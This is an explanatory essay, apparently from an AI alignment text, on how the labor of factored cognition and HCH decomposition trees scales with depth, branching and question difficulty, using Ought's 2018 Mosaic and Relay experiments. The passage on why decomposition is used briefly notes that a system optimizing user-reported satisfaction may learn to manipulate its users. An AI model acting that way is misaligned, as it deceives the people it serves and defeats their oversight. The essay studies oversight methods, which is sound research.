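# How the cost of factored cognition grows with task difficulty

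## What a decomposition tree is and how its cost is counted

Factored cognition is a way of solving a task by splitting it into small pieces and giving each piece to a worker (a person or an AI model) who sees little of the whole. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend, and Ought, a research non-profit, did much of the early experimental work on it. How useful the method is in practice depends heavily on how many pieces a task must be split into and how fast that number grows as tasks get harder.

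Suppose a family wants to know whether keeping its old car for five more years will cost less than buying a particular used one. One person could work this out alone. To factor the question, a first worker splits it into three: what the old car will cost to run, what the used car will cost to run, and what the family would pay today to switch. Three other workers each take one of these and split it into three more questions. The worker on the old car asks how many miles the family drives in a year, what fuel costs per mile in that car, and what repairs it will probably need. The worker on the used car also asks for the family's yearly mileage, and for that car's fuel and repairs. The third asks for the used car's price, the old car's resale value and the registration fees. Nine more workers answer these questions directly, each seeing only their own.

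These thirteen questions form a decomposition tree, with the family's question as its root. One worker handles each question in a workspace, a limited view that contains the question's text, the subquestions the worker has asked, and their answers. A leaf is a question that a worker answers without asking subquestions, and the car tree has nine of them. The branching factor is the number of subquestions per question, here three. Depth is the number of steps from the root to the deepest subquestion, here two. Ought's *Recursive amplification*, a chapter of a programming tutorial, counts depth the same way: depth 0 is a plain answer, depth 1 adds one layer of subquestions, and at depth 2 those subquestions have subquestions.

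A workspace can contain very little context. In the worked example in Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, the root question is 351 × 5019, and the worker assigned it can ask for 300 × 5019. Another worker answers that question in a fresh workspace, without knowing where the numbers came from. Workers can also send each other pointers, which are references to a text or dataset that the receiver may open or pass on unread. This lets a question about an entire book fit into a workspace that shows only a few sentences.

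### Why anyone would work this way

Decomposition is attractive for tasks that no single person can check. Training a model requires somebody to tell good output from bad, which one person can easily do for image labels. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) discusses tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, where one person can neither do the work nor take in enough of it to judge how well a machine did. Developers then tend to rely on something they can measure, such as user-reported satisfaction, and a system that optimizes that measure hard enough may learn to manipulate the users. If people could split the judgment into parts that one person can check, they could together supervise work too large for any of them. They might use the decomposition tree to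 produce an answer (factored generation) or to judge one that an expert or a model has already produced (factored evaluation).

Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* treats this as a problem in algorithm design. The algorithm can repeatedly call on a helpful human for perhaps 15 minutes at a time. In each call, the human starts with the same background knowledge and remembers nothing of the other calls. The question is whether enough of these calls, combined in the right way, can solve any problem to any standard. Ought thought it reasonable to expect that they can't, but considered the goal worth pursuing as a source of ideas for systems that scale well in practice.

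HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealized tree in which a human answers questions with the help of copies of the same human, who have the same help, with no limit on the number of calls. Amplification carries out one level of such a tree in practice. A human, or a stand-in for one, answers a question by consulting several copies of a model. Distillation then trains a model to produce the same answers directly, without the slower amplified process. Developers can alternate the two, so that each round starts from a better model and nobody has to build the full tree. This matters because piecing everything together by hand would take "exponentially much effort", as OpenAI said of its own toy problems.

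### Counting workspaces

A full tree with branching factor b has 1 root, b questions below it, b² below those, and so on down to b^d leaves at depth d. Call the total N. Multiplying N by b shifts every term up by one power, so subtracting N from bN cancels everything except b^(d+1) − 1. Hence, for b greater than 1,

N = (b^(d+1) − 1) / (b − 1).

The car question has b = 3 and d = 2, so its tree has (27 − 1)/2 = 13 workspaces. (With b = 1, the tree is a chain of d + 1 workspaces.) At b = 3, a tree of depth 5 has 364 workspaces and one of depth 10 has 88,573. Ought (2018) generally allowed participants 90 seconds per workspace in its early experiments with reading-comprehension questions. At that pace, the depth-5 tree takes about 9 hours of labor and the depth-10 tree about 2,214 hours, somewhat more than a year of full-time work for one person.

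The branching factor matters almost as much as the depth. The prompt in Ought's *Asking subquestions*, another chapter of the tutorial, requests two to five subquestions from a language model. Over ten levels, the two ends of that range are a factor of about 6,000 apart:

| Branching factor | Workspaces, depth 5 | Labor hours at 90 seconds | Workspaces, depth 10 | Labor hours at 90 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
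| 2 | 63 | 1.6 | 2,047 | 51 |
| 3 | 364 | 9.1 | 88,573 | 2,214 |
| 5 | 3,906 | 98 | 12,207,031 | 305,176 |

A shallow tree can also take a lot of labor. Ought's *Factored Cognition* opens with a thought experiment in which a person has 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate to 100 fast copies of themselves, each of which also has 15 minutes. One layer of copies makes 101 workspaces and about 25 hours of labor. If each copy has 100 assistants of its own, there are 10,101 workspaces and 2,525 hours of labor, slightly more than the three-way tree needs at depth 10.

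Real trees are less regular than this because workers stop splitting when a question looks easy, so the formula gives an upper bound on cost for a given maximum branching factor and depth. Some designs replace the depth limit with budgets. Each workspace starts with a budget, the worker gives part of it to each subquestion, and whatever a subquestion doesn't use is returned. The designer then sets the maximum cost in advance, and harder questions get worse answers instead of costing more.

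### Labor, waiting time and repeated questions

Total work, the labor hours or model calls summed over the whole tree, differs from elapsed time, the wait between asking the root question and getting its answer. With enough workers, all 59,049 leaves of the depth-10 tree can be answered at once, so the wait depends on the longest path, which has ten turns of asking, one leaf, and ten turns of combining answers. At 90 seconds a turn, those 21 turns take just over half an hour. Counting the combining turns separately also raises the labor from 2,214 hours to about 2,950. If 90 seconds covers both asking and combining, the labor stays at 2,214 hours and the wait drops to about 17 minutes. The depth-5 tree has roughly 1/243 as many workspaces, but its answer still takes more than half as long.

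So a large tree can finish quickly and still take a huge amount of work. It can also be slow. If every subquestion has to wait for the answer to the one before it, only one person works at a time and elapsed time equals total work, so 2,214 hours of work takes 92 days around the clock. Some of this waiting can be worthwhile because, as Ought points out in the tutorial, when subquestions run in parallel, earlier answers can't influence what the worker asks next. For example, a worker who learns that the old car needs a new engine might well skip the question about its fuel.

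The number of workspaces can also exceed the number of distinct questions. The car tree has thirteen workspaces but only twelve distinct questions, because two workers ask for the family's yearly mileage. If the system reuses saved answers, it only has to answer that question once. Ought describes such a cache in its taxonomy and notes that it works especially well with pointers. If a worker chose an action without opening a pointer, the system can reuse that action whatever the pointer contains. Reuse saves very little in the car tree, but in deeper trees nearly all the workspaces can be repeats.

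The last quantity is the overhead factor, which is the total work in the tree divided by the work one person or model needs for the undivided task. Thirteen workspaces at 90 seconds each take nearly 20 minutes, so if one person can settle the car question in ten minutes, the overhead factor is about two. Christiano and colleagues expected real overheads to be high, since solving the parts of an interesting problem independently can be far less efficient than thinking about it as a whole. Researchers can measure the factor only on tasks that one person or model can finish alone, which excludes the tasks that motivated the approach.

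### What makes a question harder

The formula for cost is exponential in the tree's depth. How much depth a harder question needs depends on what makes it hard, so cost may not grow exponentially with difficulty.

A harder task may simply involve more reading. CeSIA's *Task Decomposition*, in a textbook on AI safety, uses the standard example of summarizing a book by summarizing each chapter separately. Suppose each leaf covers one page and each worker above combines three results. A 243-page book then needs a tree of depth 5, with 364 workspaces, and an archive of 59,049 pages needs depth 10, with 88,573. The archive is 243 times as long and needs about 243 times as many workspaces, roughly one and a half per page in both cases. The number of workspaces grows exponentially with depth, but depth grows only with the logarithm of the length, so the total stays roughly proportional to length.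 This holds only if each page contributes to the answer separately. Checking whether any two pages contradict each other would mean comparing 29,403 pairs for the book alone.

Extra reasoning steps can add a little work or a lot, depending on how many wrong turns the workers have to explore, which the number of steps in the finished solution doesn't measure. If each line of a twenty-line proof follows from the one before, twenty workers can check it by taking a line each. But suppose a puzzle takes ten moves, each with three options, and nobody can rule out an option without following it to the end. The workers then have to explore the same depth-10 tree as before, and an eleventh move would triple its size.

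Conceptual distance is the gap between what a question presupposes and what the worker already knows. Ought gives the example "What does a field theory look like in which supersymmetry is spontaneously broken?" The question is short, but someone new to physics probably couldn't answer it well in 15 minutes. They would have to ask what a field theory is, then what the words in that explanation mean, and so on. Many questions in the resulting tree are repeats. Suppose there are ten layers of concepts below the root question, with three concepts in each layer, and every explanation relies on all three concepts in the layer below. There are then only 31 distinct questions, which take less than an hour to answer at 90 seconds each. Without saved answers, the tree would have 88,573 workspaces, because workers in every branch would have to ask about the basics again. Actual savings would be smaller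 than in this idealized example, because two workers rarely phrase a question identically and an explanation that suits one may not suit the other.

Finally, the asker may need to be surer of the answer. If every workspace has to be right for the root answer to be right, and each is right 99% of the time, then a tree of 364 workspaces gives the right answer less than 3% of the time. This model is pessimistic, since a worker higher up may notice a bad answer and discard it, but EleutherAI, an AI research group, did find in an early test of factored cognition with language models that mistakes became more frequent as depth increased. Giving each workspace to three workers and taking the majority answer triples the labor, but it raises the tree's chance of being right to about 90% if the workers' errors are independent. Ought (2020) collected about 7.5 judgments per step when it asked people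 to evaluate small trees of arguments about movie reviews, and the judges disagreed so widely that the results still depended on how the researchers combined their votes. Ought traced many of the wrongly accepted claims to steps that were too complex for the judges, and it proposed making the steps simpler, which requires larger trees.

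## Why the HCH tree is expected to grow exponentially

HCH puts no limit on the number of workspaces, so the size of the tree depends only on the question and how the human splits it. Paul Christiano, who came up with the idea, imagines a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine in *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018). The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had access to the same machine, so consulting it amounts to consulting a copy of Hugh.

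This definition allows the tree to be infinite. A commenter on the post pointed out that if Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the tree never ends and nobody does any work. The tree ends only if Hugh answers what he can and splits the rest into easier questions, by some measure of difficulty that can't keep decreasing forever.

The simplest way to make the recursion end is a depth limit. Combined with a limit on subquestions, this caps the total labor, but the cap can be very high. Another commenter, cousin_it, asked what HCH could do with ten levels of people who each think for one day and ask ten questions. That tree has 1,111,111,111 workspaces, or about three million years of labor. Christiano guessed that it could get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if workers could use pointers. He added that this was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it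 replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

Giving workers a budget to divide among their subquestions caps the total number of calls, but the depth of the tree grows slowly with the budget. With three subquestions per question, a thousand calls cover five full levels below the root, and a million calls cover twelve. Ought would ideally like to guarantee that any achievable standard of answer can be reached with some finite budget, but that budget could still be far too large to be practical.

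HCH also has a "weak" and a "strong" form. In weak HCH, workers exchange ordinary text, so each message has to be short enough for one person to read. In strong HCH, messages can contain pointers, and a worker can send follow-up messages to someone they have already consulted. Follow-ups avoid some repeated explanation, although each is another call. Neither form limits the number of workspaces, but the strong form allows larger trees because workers can pass on more data than would fit in a readable message.

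### Two recurrences

Suppose a question has size n and a worker splits it into two subquestions. Let T(n) be the number of workspaces needed, including the worker's own. If each subquestion is half the size, and workers answer questions of size 1 directly, then

T(n) = 2T(n/2) + 1, with T(1) = 1.

A question of size 64 reaches size 1 after six halvings, so its tree has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 64 = 127 workspaces. When n is a power of two, the tree for a question of size n has 2n − 1 workspaces. At the 90 seconds per workspace used earlier, 127 workspaces take a little over three hours of labor.

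Now suppose that each subquestion is only one step easier than the question above it:

T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, with T(0) = 1.

Adding 1 to both sides gives T(n) + 1 = 2(T(n − 1) + 1), so T(n) + 1 doubles with every step. It equals 2 when n = 0, so T(n) = 2^(n+1) − 1. For n = 64, this is about 3.7 × 10^19 workspaces. If each workspace takes 90 seconds, eight billion people working without a break would need about 13,000 years.

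Either tree has 2^(d+1) − 1 workspaces when its depth is d, so both grow exponentially with depth. But the first tree needs a depth of only log₂ n, while the second needs a depth of n, so only the second grows exponentially with the size of the task.

The toy problems that Christiano and colleagues used to test amplification include both kinds of split. In one problem, a worker has to find where an item ends up after the same shuffle is applied k times. The worker can ask where the item is after half the shuffles, then where an item starting from that position ends up after the other half. For 32 shuffles this takes 63 workspaces, about twice the 32 lookups needed to follow the item one shuffle at a time. In another problem, a worker has to add up a function's values over every string of six binary digits that matches a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*, where a star can be either digit. The worker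 asks for the sum with the first star set to 0 and the sum with it set to 1, then adds the two answers. Six stars give a tree of 127 workspaces, and each additional star would roughly double it.

But a pattern with six stars also covers 64 strings, so this tree has about two workspaces per string. The tree grows exponentially with the number of stars but linearly with the number of strings. A claim that cost grows exponentially with difficulty therefore means little without a stated measure of difficulty.

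There are many cases in between:

| How a question of size n splits | Depth for n = 64 | Workspaces for n = 64 | Growth with n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One subquestion, one step easier | 64 | 65 | Linear |
| Two subquestions, half the size | 6 | 127 | Linear |
| Four subquestions, half the size | 6 | 5,461 | About n² |
| Two subquestions, 10% smaller | 40 | 2.2 × 10^12 | About n^6.6 |
| Two subquestions, one step easier | 64 | 3.7 × 10^19 | Exponential |

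The fourth row shows that a tree can be too large to run in practice even when its growth isn't exponential. The growth in that row is polynomial, meaning that it is bounded by a fixed power of n.

The tree stays small even with uneven splits, as long as the sizes of the two subquestions add up to the size of the original. It then ends in n leaves of size 1 and has 2n − 1 workspaces. The tree grows much larger when splitting adds to the total work. In the last row of the table, two questions of size 63 replace one of size 64, so the combined size nearly doubles at the first level and keeps growing at almost that rate for many levels. This growth requires at least two hard subquestions. If one is a step easier than the original and the other is trivial, a question of size 64 needs only 129 workspaces.

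### Which recurrence open-ended questions follow

Questions about lists are easy to split into smaller questions. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) discusses how to choose the best vacation spot when a person can compare only two at a time. The depth of an amplification tree for this task grows with the logarithm of the number of places. If each worker splits their list evenly between two others, 1,024 places require ten levels and 2,047 workspaces.

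It's much less clear what happens with a question like "Which of these two designs for a public transit system is better?" Christiano and colleagues sketch a tree for it with 28 questions on four levels, including the root. The root splits into questions about usefulness, cost and possible risks. The cost question splits into non-financial costs, construction, maintenance and how to weigh immediate costs against distant ones. That last question leads to others about interest rates, returns on other investments and "our intrinsic time preferences".

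The top of this tree looks like an ordinary division of labor, and construction costs are presumably a smaller topic than the whole comparison. Further down, the questions don't clearly get easier at a steady rate. For one question, the worker has to evaluate current transit usage, correct for measurement problems and extrapolate the trends, which is a lot for 15 minutes. Another requires assessing each route or group of users, so its branching factor depends on the city. Several branches also need the same background. A worker forecasting ridership and a worker estimating how much construction will disrupt the city both have to know who travels where, and if each finds this out separately, the subquestions together take more work than the original question would take undivided.

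The tree could grow faster for mathematical proofs. A commenter on Christiano's post imagined Hugh trying to prove a conjecture by asking for three lemmas, each of which leads to a request for three more. Mathematicians generally can't tell in advance how hard a lemma will be, and two of the three might be nearly as hard as the conjecture itself. In that case the tree would follow something close to the exponential recurrence.

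There might also be questions that splitting doesn't make easier. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, raises the possibility that some hard tasks depend on flashes of insight that trees of humans can't reproduce. If every way of splitting such a question leaves a subquestion that is just as hard, the recurrence has no finite solution, and a larger budget doesn't help.

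There is little evidence on this. Christiano and colleagues offer the transit tree as an illustration, without estimating how hard its parts are, and they say that their experiments "don't shed any light" on whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks. They also stress that the decomposition doesn't have to be efficient for their purposes, because they would train a model instead of running the tree. Timing people on whole questions and separately on the subquestions would provide some evidence, at least for questions that one person can finish. If the times for the parts add up to about the time for the whole at every level, the tree is practical to run. The best guess is probably that open-ended questions mix the two kinds of split, with topics dividing fairly cleanly near the top and shared background or hard subproblems dominating below, so that the whole tree takes roughly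 as much work as its worst branches.

### What an unlimited tree could answer

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they require, gives an idea of what HCH could do if the amount of computation didn't matter. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the length of the question. There is no separate limit on time, which can grow exponentially.

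Irving and colleagues link amplification to PSPACE, the class of problems that recursion of polynomial depth can solve. Their argument replaces the human with a polynomial-time algorithm, whose number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the question's length. Suppose a game lasts 64 moves, with two legal options at each move. To find out whether the first player can force a win, the worker at the root asks the same question about each of the two possible next positions, which have 63 moves left. Checking whether either answer favors the first player is easy, as is the equivalent check at every lower level. The tree follows the one-step-easier recurrence, so it has 3.7 × 10^19 workspaces. A single computer could explore it in little memory, though not in little time, by following one branch at a time and storing only the path to its current position, which contains at most 65 positions.

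In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger reached PSPACE differently, by having the human simulate a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each worker receives the machine's state and tape contents, carries out one step, and passes the result on as a single subquestion. This gives a chain instead of a branching tree, but the chain can be exponentially long because a machine with polynomial memory can run for exponentially many steps.

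He soon improved the result in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, which shows that even weak HCH can solve every problem in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. A worker finds the machine's state and current symbol at step i by asking up to three questions about step i − 1, so workers never pass the whole tape. Even when i is exponentially large, its digits fit in a short message. Strong HCH can solve any decidable problem, meaning any problem for which some procedure always finishes with the right answer. Its workers use pointers to the tape, so the tape's length no longer matters.

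These proofs treat each answer from below as free. Hubinger assumes that the human can consult a trained model of unlimited strength, and the human's polynomial running time covers only their own reading and writing. The results therefore say which questions HCH could answer and leave out what it would cost to run. (Debate also reaches PSPACE, with a judge who follows one path through the tree, and according to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) the judge needs a number of queries that grows only logarithmically.)

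Modelling the human as a polynomial-time algorithm is also unrealistic. A commenter on Hubinger's post noted that he couldn't multiply a trillion numbers together, even though this is a polynomial-time problem, but could solve small instances of problems thought to be much harder in general. Complexity classes describe how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with the length of the input, whereas a person has a fixed amount of time and attention. Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only", and it seems right to treat all of these results that way.

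### When stored answers shrink the tree

As in the earlier physics example, storing answers can make an otherwise impossibly large tree manageable if it has few distinct subquestions. Another of Christiano and colleagues' toy problems has a list of 64 variables, some with a stated value and the rest each computed from two earlier variables. To evaluate a computed variable, a worker asks for the values of those two. Suppose that the first two variables have stated values and that each later one depends on the two immediately before it. Evaluating the last variable then takes about 2.1 × 10^13 workspaces without storage, but there are only 64 distinct questions about variables. This list is much worse than average, because when the earlier variables are chosen at random, as Christiano and colleagues chose them, the average tree for the last variable has only about 27 such questions.

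Hubinger's proof for EXP has the same structure. Finding the machine's state after ten steps can take nearly 14,000 workspaces, although there are at most 121 distinct questions. But storing answers doesn't make every problem in EXP tractable, because a machine that runs for exponentially many steps can give rise to exponentially many distinct questions. Storing answers doesn't help with the pattern problem either, because each of its 127 questions covers a different set of strings.

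Differences in wording limit the savings when questions are written in ordinary language. The transit tree contains "Identify comparable projects and estimate their costs" under construction and "Search for comparable projects" under maintenance. A person would see that these overlap, but a system that matches exact text would send both to new workers. A question with ten places where either of two words would work equally well has 1,024 possible wordings. Workers also add context from their own branch, such as the purpose of the answer or how precise it must be, which makes exact matches even rarer.

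Ought suggests automation that learns when two natural-language questions probably mean the same thing. This would save more work, but it introduces a new kind of error, in which the system reuses the answer to a different question. For example, a search for transit projects with comparable construction costs might return the wrong projects for somebody estimating maintenance. If a thousand branches rely on one wrong stored answer, they also all repeat the same mistake, whereas a thousand separate workers would probably have made different ones. Looser matching therefore makes the tree smaller but less reliable, and how worthwhile it is depends on how well the system recognizes questions that are the same.

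### Whether the size of HCH matters

Some of HCH's supporters can accept all of this without counting it against HCH. Christiano introduced HCH as a precise way of specifying "a human's enlightened judgment", and called it an "inaccessible ideal". On this view, HCH defines what a good answer is, and nobody has to run it. A chess position can have a best move even if no computer can find it. Hubinger likewise treats HCH as the limit that one kind of amplification approaches with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

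Christiano proposed versions of HCH that could be built. In one, a prediction algorithm predicts what a human would say after consulting the algorithm's own predictions. This system can't be more capable than the algorithm inside it, and Christiano suspected it would be somewhat less capable. So people who want to use HCH as a target already expect some gap between it and what they can build.

Critics doubt that anyone could measure this distance. cousin_it pointed out that HCH's definition is circular and that more than one pattern of answers might satisfy it. For example, the machine could return a message so persuasive that everyone who reads it returns the same message. Christiano agreed that HCH isn't uniquely defined when the chain of questions never ends, and that someone would have to rule out bad solutions. A depth limit solves this problem, since the workers at the bottom answer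 without help and all the answers above follow from theirs. But the definition then refers to a specific finite tree, and its size matters again to anyone who wants to know its answer.

One commenter on Hubinger's post argued from the complexity results that if HCH can solve problems that no physical machine can solve in practice, then no physical machine can behave exactly as HCH would. Arguments that HCH is safe would therefore not establish that a real system trained to approximate it is safe. A reply accepted the main point but argued that it only shows the need for guarantees that also cover imperfect systems. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* objects more broadly that there seems to be no "concrete setup" in which all the parts of the scheme work together, and that answers to one difficulty tend to make others worse.

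HCH's supporters are right that a definition can be meaningful even if it takes a lot of work to compute. But the claim that HCH's answers would be good is a prediction about deep trees, and people can test it directly only on shallow ones. In cousin_it's example, where each person asks ten questions and works for one day, a tree of depth 2 takes 111 days of labor, depth 3 takes 1,111 days, or more than four working years, and depth 4 takes about 44 working years. A well-funded group might complete a tree of depth 4, but the tree that Christiano thought might reach general relativity has a depth of 9.

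## Reading-comprehension questions answered by groups of people, 2018

Shallow trees take little enough work to test with real people, as Ought did in the second half of 2018. By July, Ought had run only informal tests with single users (Ought, 2018). It wanted to learn how much harder a question becomes when isolated workers share it than when one person does the whole breakdown alone, and it expected a session with several users to provide evidence with little effort. By the end of the year, Ought had run about 100 participant-hours of experiments. Half went to Mosaic, a web app in which participants build decomposition trees, and half to Relay, in which they take turns on a single shared workspace.

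### How the Mosaic sessions worked

Ought held seven Mosaic sessions online, about one a week. Each lasted an hour and had 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations. The sessions totaled about 50 participant-hours, so most probably had close to seven participants. Six of the sessions used reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, which at the time asked multiple-choice questions about passages of several hundred words.

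Participants saw one workspace at a time and usually had 90 seconds for each. Ought had planned for a human manager to assign the work, but this was harder than expected, so it used an automatic scheduler instead. The scheduler kept two people from working in the same workspace at once, spread the work evenly over the root questions, and made sure subquestions had answers before anyone returned to the question above them.

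In Mosaic, workers divide a time budget among their subquestions. Suppose a root question gets 30 minutes. The first worker spends 90 seconds splitting it into three subquestions, gives each one 9 minutes, and keeps 90 seconds to combine the answers. If the next three workers do the same, each of their subquestions gets 2 minutes. Half an hour is therefore enough for about two levels of subquestions. Participants never settled on a rule for what to do with time they couldn't use well, so some of it may have been wasted.

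Ought came to think that the time limits made people frantic and the questions harder than necessary. It dropped the limits for the last of the seven sessions and became more optimistic about limiting the text that goes into and out of a workspace, for example to 400 characters, or about 70 words. A character limit also keeps workers from learning the whole context. But it doesn't limit the labor per workspace, so the number of workspaces is no longer a measure of the hours a tree takes.

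### At least an hour for a ten-minute question

Ought found that reading-comprehension questions that take one person 5–10 minutes take "at least 1-2 hours" with factored cognition. The ratio between these times ranges from 60/10 = 6 to 120/5 = 24. If the five-minute questions took an hour and the ten-minute questions took two, the ratio is 12 for both. The ratio could also be higher than 24, because "1-2 hours" is a minimum.

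Ought doesn't say whether these are hours of labor or hours of session time. If they are labor hours, the overhead factor is 6 to 24. If they are session hours, 6 to 24 is a ratio of elapsed times, and the overhead factor depends on how many people worked on each question.

The second session had five root questions, so if 7 to 10 people spent the full hour on them, each question got 1.4 to 2 hours of labor. The real figure is lower, since some of the hour went to discussing strategy and feedback. The table uses this estimate to work out the possible readings. Its last column divides the labor by 90 seconds to estimate the number of workspace visits.

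| Meaning of "1-2 hours" | Labor per question | Overhead factor | Estimated visits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labor hours | 1–2 hours | 6–24 | 40–80 |
| Session hours, group shared among five questions | 1.4–4 hours | 8–48 | 56–160 |
| Session hours, whole group on one question | 7–20 hours | 42–240 | 280–800 |

The last row is unlikely because the scheduler spread people over several questions. It is harder to choose between the other two. Ought writes that participants answered all five questions in the second session, which fits the first row. But over the seven sessions they solved only a few of the questions they tried, and Ought blamed the one-hour limit, which makes more sense if the hours are session hours. These numbers probably support nothing more precise than an overhead factor between 6 and 50. Ought also doesn't describe timing anyone on the undivided questions, so the solo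 figure may be a rough guess.

Ought released diagrams of the second session's five trees, but its report doesn't give their sizes, so the number of workspaces is also an estimate. There are fewer workspaces than visits, because any workspace that has subquestions needs a second visit to combine their answers. For example, a tree with three subquestions per question and a depth of 3 has 40 workspaces, of which 13 need a second visit. That makes 53 visits, or about 80 minutes of labor. On the first two readings, an SAT question needed roughly 30 to 120 workspaces if nearly everyone used their full 90 seconds.

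Working in real isolation may take more effort than these sessions suggest. At 90 seconds a turn, a participant can make 40 visits in an hour. With five trees, each person saw about eight workspaces from every tree and probably had a fair idea of the passage by the end. People who each saw only one workspace would presumably need more explanation. On the other hand, the participants were still learning. Ought felt confident that they could come to solve SAT questions reliably with "a bit more iteration and more total time per question", and practice might also have made them faster.

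These figures are all for questions of one difficulty, so they don't show how the overhead grows with difficulty. Two simple assumptions give very different estimates. Suppose a question takes one person 7.5 minutes, and a tree of depth 3 needs 12 times as much labor. A task 27 times as long would take one person a little under three and a half hours. If the overhead stays at 12, the tree takes about 40 hours of labor. If the overhead instead comes from explaining the context again at each level, every level multiplies it by about 2.3 (the cube root of 12). The longer task needs three more levels if each worker splits it three ways, so its overhead is 144 and the tree takes nearly 490 hours.

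### Passing a problem along without a tree

In Relay, each participant works on a problem for ten minutes, and the next participant continues from their notes and code. The problems came from Project Euler, a website with math puzzles that people solve by writing short programs. By Ought's count, 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts, for a total of about 47 hours. They solved four of the 40 problems they attempted.

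*Solving Math Problems by Relay* puts the time one of its players would need alone at 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The average relay got 70 minutes in total. Many of the 36 unsolved problems therefore received no more work than one person might have needed, so the failures to solve them are weak evidence about overhead.

Overhead varied a lot between problems. Players solved one called Prize Strings in three turns, or half an hour at most, with hardly any overhead. The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on Pandigital Step Numbers without solving it. The overhead had already passed 4.5 when that chain ended, even assuming one person would have needed the full 90 minutes. A one-line bug was still in the code when it reached the last player, because ten minutes was too little time to understand such a large program and find the mistake.

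The main overhead in a relay is the time players spend catching up. One player, commenting on Goldhaber and Evans's post, remembered opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the whole turn to read. Suppose a problem needs an hour of progress and each turn lasts 10 minutes. If each player spends 5 minutes reading, the relay takes 12 players and two hours. If they spend 8 minutes reading, it takes 30 players and five hours, and if they spend all 10, it never finishes. So a relay can fail completely without any exponential growth, because the notes get longer as the work goes on. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a step that didn't require understanding the full problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

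Relay results can't separate the effect of splitting up the work from the players' skill. Ought acknowledged that some participants couldn't have solved these problems alone, so a failed relay might also have failed if any one of its players had worked alone. Skill can also make relays look better than they are. In one second-hand account from a participant, the notes were mostly useless, and eventually a single strong player would ignore them and solve the whole problem in one turn. To tell these effects apart, Ought would have had to time the same people on similar problems without the relay, but it didn't make this comparison rigorously.

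Before anyone had played, one outside researcher predicted that the slowdown would rise steeply with difficulty. He expected a problem that might take one person five hours to take a relay more than fifty times as long, which means over 250 hours of labor and 1,500 players. He thought a 45-minute problem was much more doable, because its solution could probably be explained within ten minutes. The low success rate fits his pessimism, but no relay came close to 1,500 turns, so his prediction about difficulty remains untested.

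### How many people a larger platform would need

After reading about these experiments, someone outside Ought estimated how many users a platform like Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, would need to run them and answer a root question within three hours at any time of day. They assumed 15 to 300 workspaces per tree, with one to five actions in each, and arrived at 600 to 36,000 users. They called their inputs sloppy and probably overconfident, and added that a tree could take longer if many subquestions had to wait for one another.

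At 90 seconds per action, these trees would take between 23 minutes and 37.5 hours of labor, which a few dozen people could supply in an afternoon. The estimated number of users is much higher partly because most users are inactive at any given time. Keeping users isolated also raises the number, because each user was assumed to be able to work on only 10% to 70% of the workspaces in a tree before picking up clues about the rest. The range of tree sizes is wide enough to include the estimate above for SAT questions, but doesn't confirm it, because both are the same kind of guess.

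Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's co-founder and chief executive, replied that Ought was deliberately keeping its experiments small. The setup was changing from week to week, and he thought scaling up at any point so far would have been a mistake.

### Letting informed people answer whole subtrees

To reduce the work required, Ought added oracles to Mosaic. An oracle is a participant with unlimited time and full background information who answers a subquestion directly, so nobody has to decompose it further. Ought used oracles for the subquestions that seemed least informative, such as those where decomposition would clearly work, and left the more interesting ones to ordinary participants.

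An oracle can save ordinary participants a lot of work. A three-way tree of depth 5 has 364 workspaces. If the oracle answers two of the three subquestions at every level, participants only have to follow the third, so they complete 6 workspaces and the oracle gives 10 answers. Each further level then adds three questions instead of tripling the tree.

But this tests only the path that the participants follow. An oracle's answer is probably better than what a subtree of isolated workers would have produced, and it may also fit the question above it better, because the oracle knows what the answer is for. So the experiment doesn't measure how often those subtrees would have gone wrong or whether the workers above would have noticed. Someone also has to judge in advance which subtrees are uninformative, and a subquestion that looks routine to a person who has read the passage might be difficult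 for one who hasn't. The labor needed for the full tree also remains unknown, because nobody builds it.

### Why Ought stopped splitting up the work itself

In March 2019, Ought switched from factored generation to factored evaluation, which means judging existing answers. One reason was that, after a few experiments, Ought had realized that factored generation needs "extremely large trees of work" for tasks of any interesting complexity. Oracles could replace most of the tree, but someone still had to choose which parts to explore. If an adversary makes that choice and wins by finding a place where decomposition fails, the experiment is already close to factored evaluation.

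Two of Ought's other reasons also concern wasted labor. If an expert or a trained model can already give a good answer, there's little point in rebuilding it from small pieces. And checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku.

Ought didn't put a number on "extremely large", so this is a judgment from experience. It's plausible, since SAT questions already seem to have taken dozens of workspaces and are far easier than the tasks that motivated the research. One later commentator on Ought's work never expected a small number of people to solve the hardest exercises in a textbook they hadn't read, at least without extra tricks such as automatic decomposition or stored answers, and he doubted that Ought had expected it either. On this view, if a small group failed at such an exercise, that would be weak evidence against factored cognition, because the group could never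 have built a large enough tree.

Mosaic had no automation of this kind, but a separate prototype called Affable did. Ought's engineer Derek Elkins used it to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language that can express any computation. He worked through two small examples by hand, and Affable stored his actions. It could then evaluate every later expression without human help, including ones that never finish. The human labor stayed fixed however large the computation became, although the computer still had to do all the steps. Two examples were enough because the lambda calculus has only a few rules, and they can cover them all. An SAT passage has no such short list of rules, so it's much less clear how far stored actions would have reduced the work in the Mosaic sessions.

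## Judging expert answers through subquestions, 2019–2020

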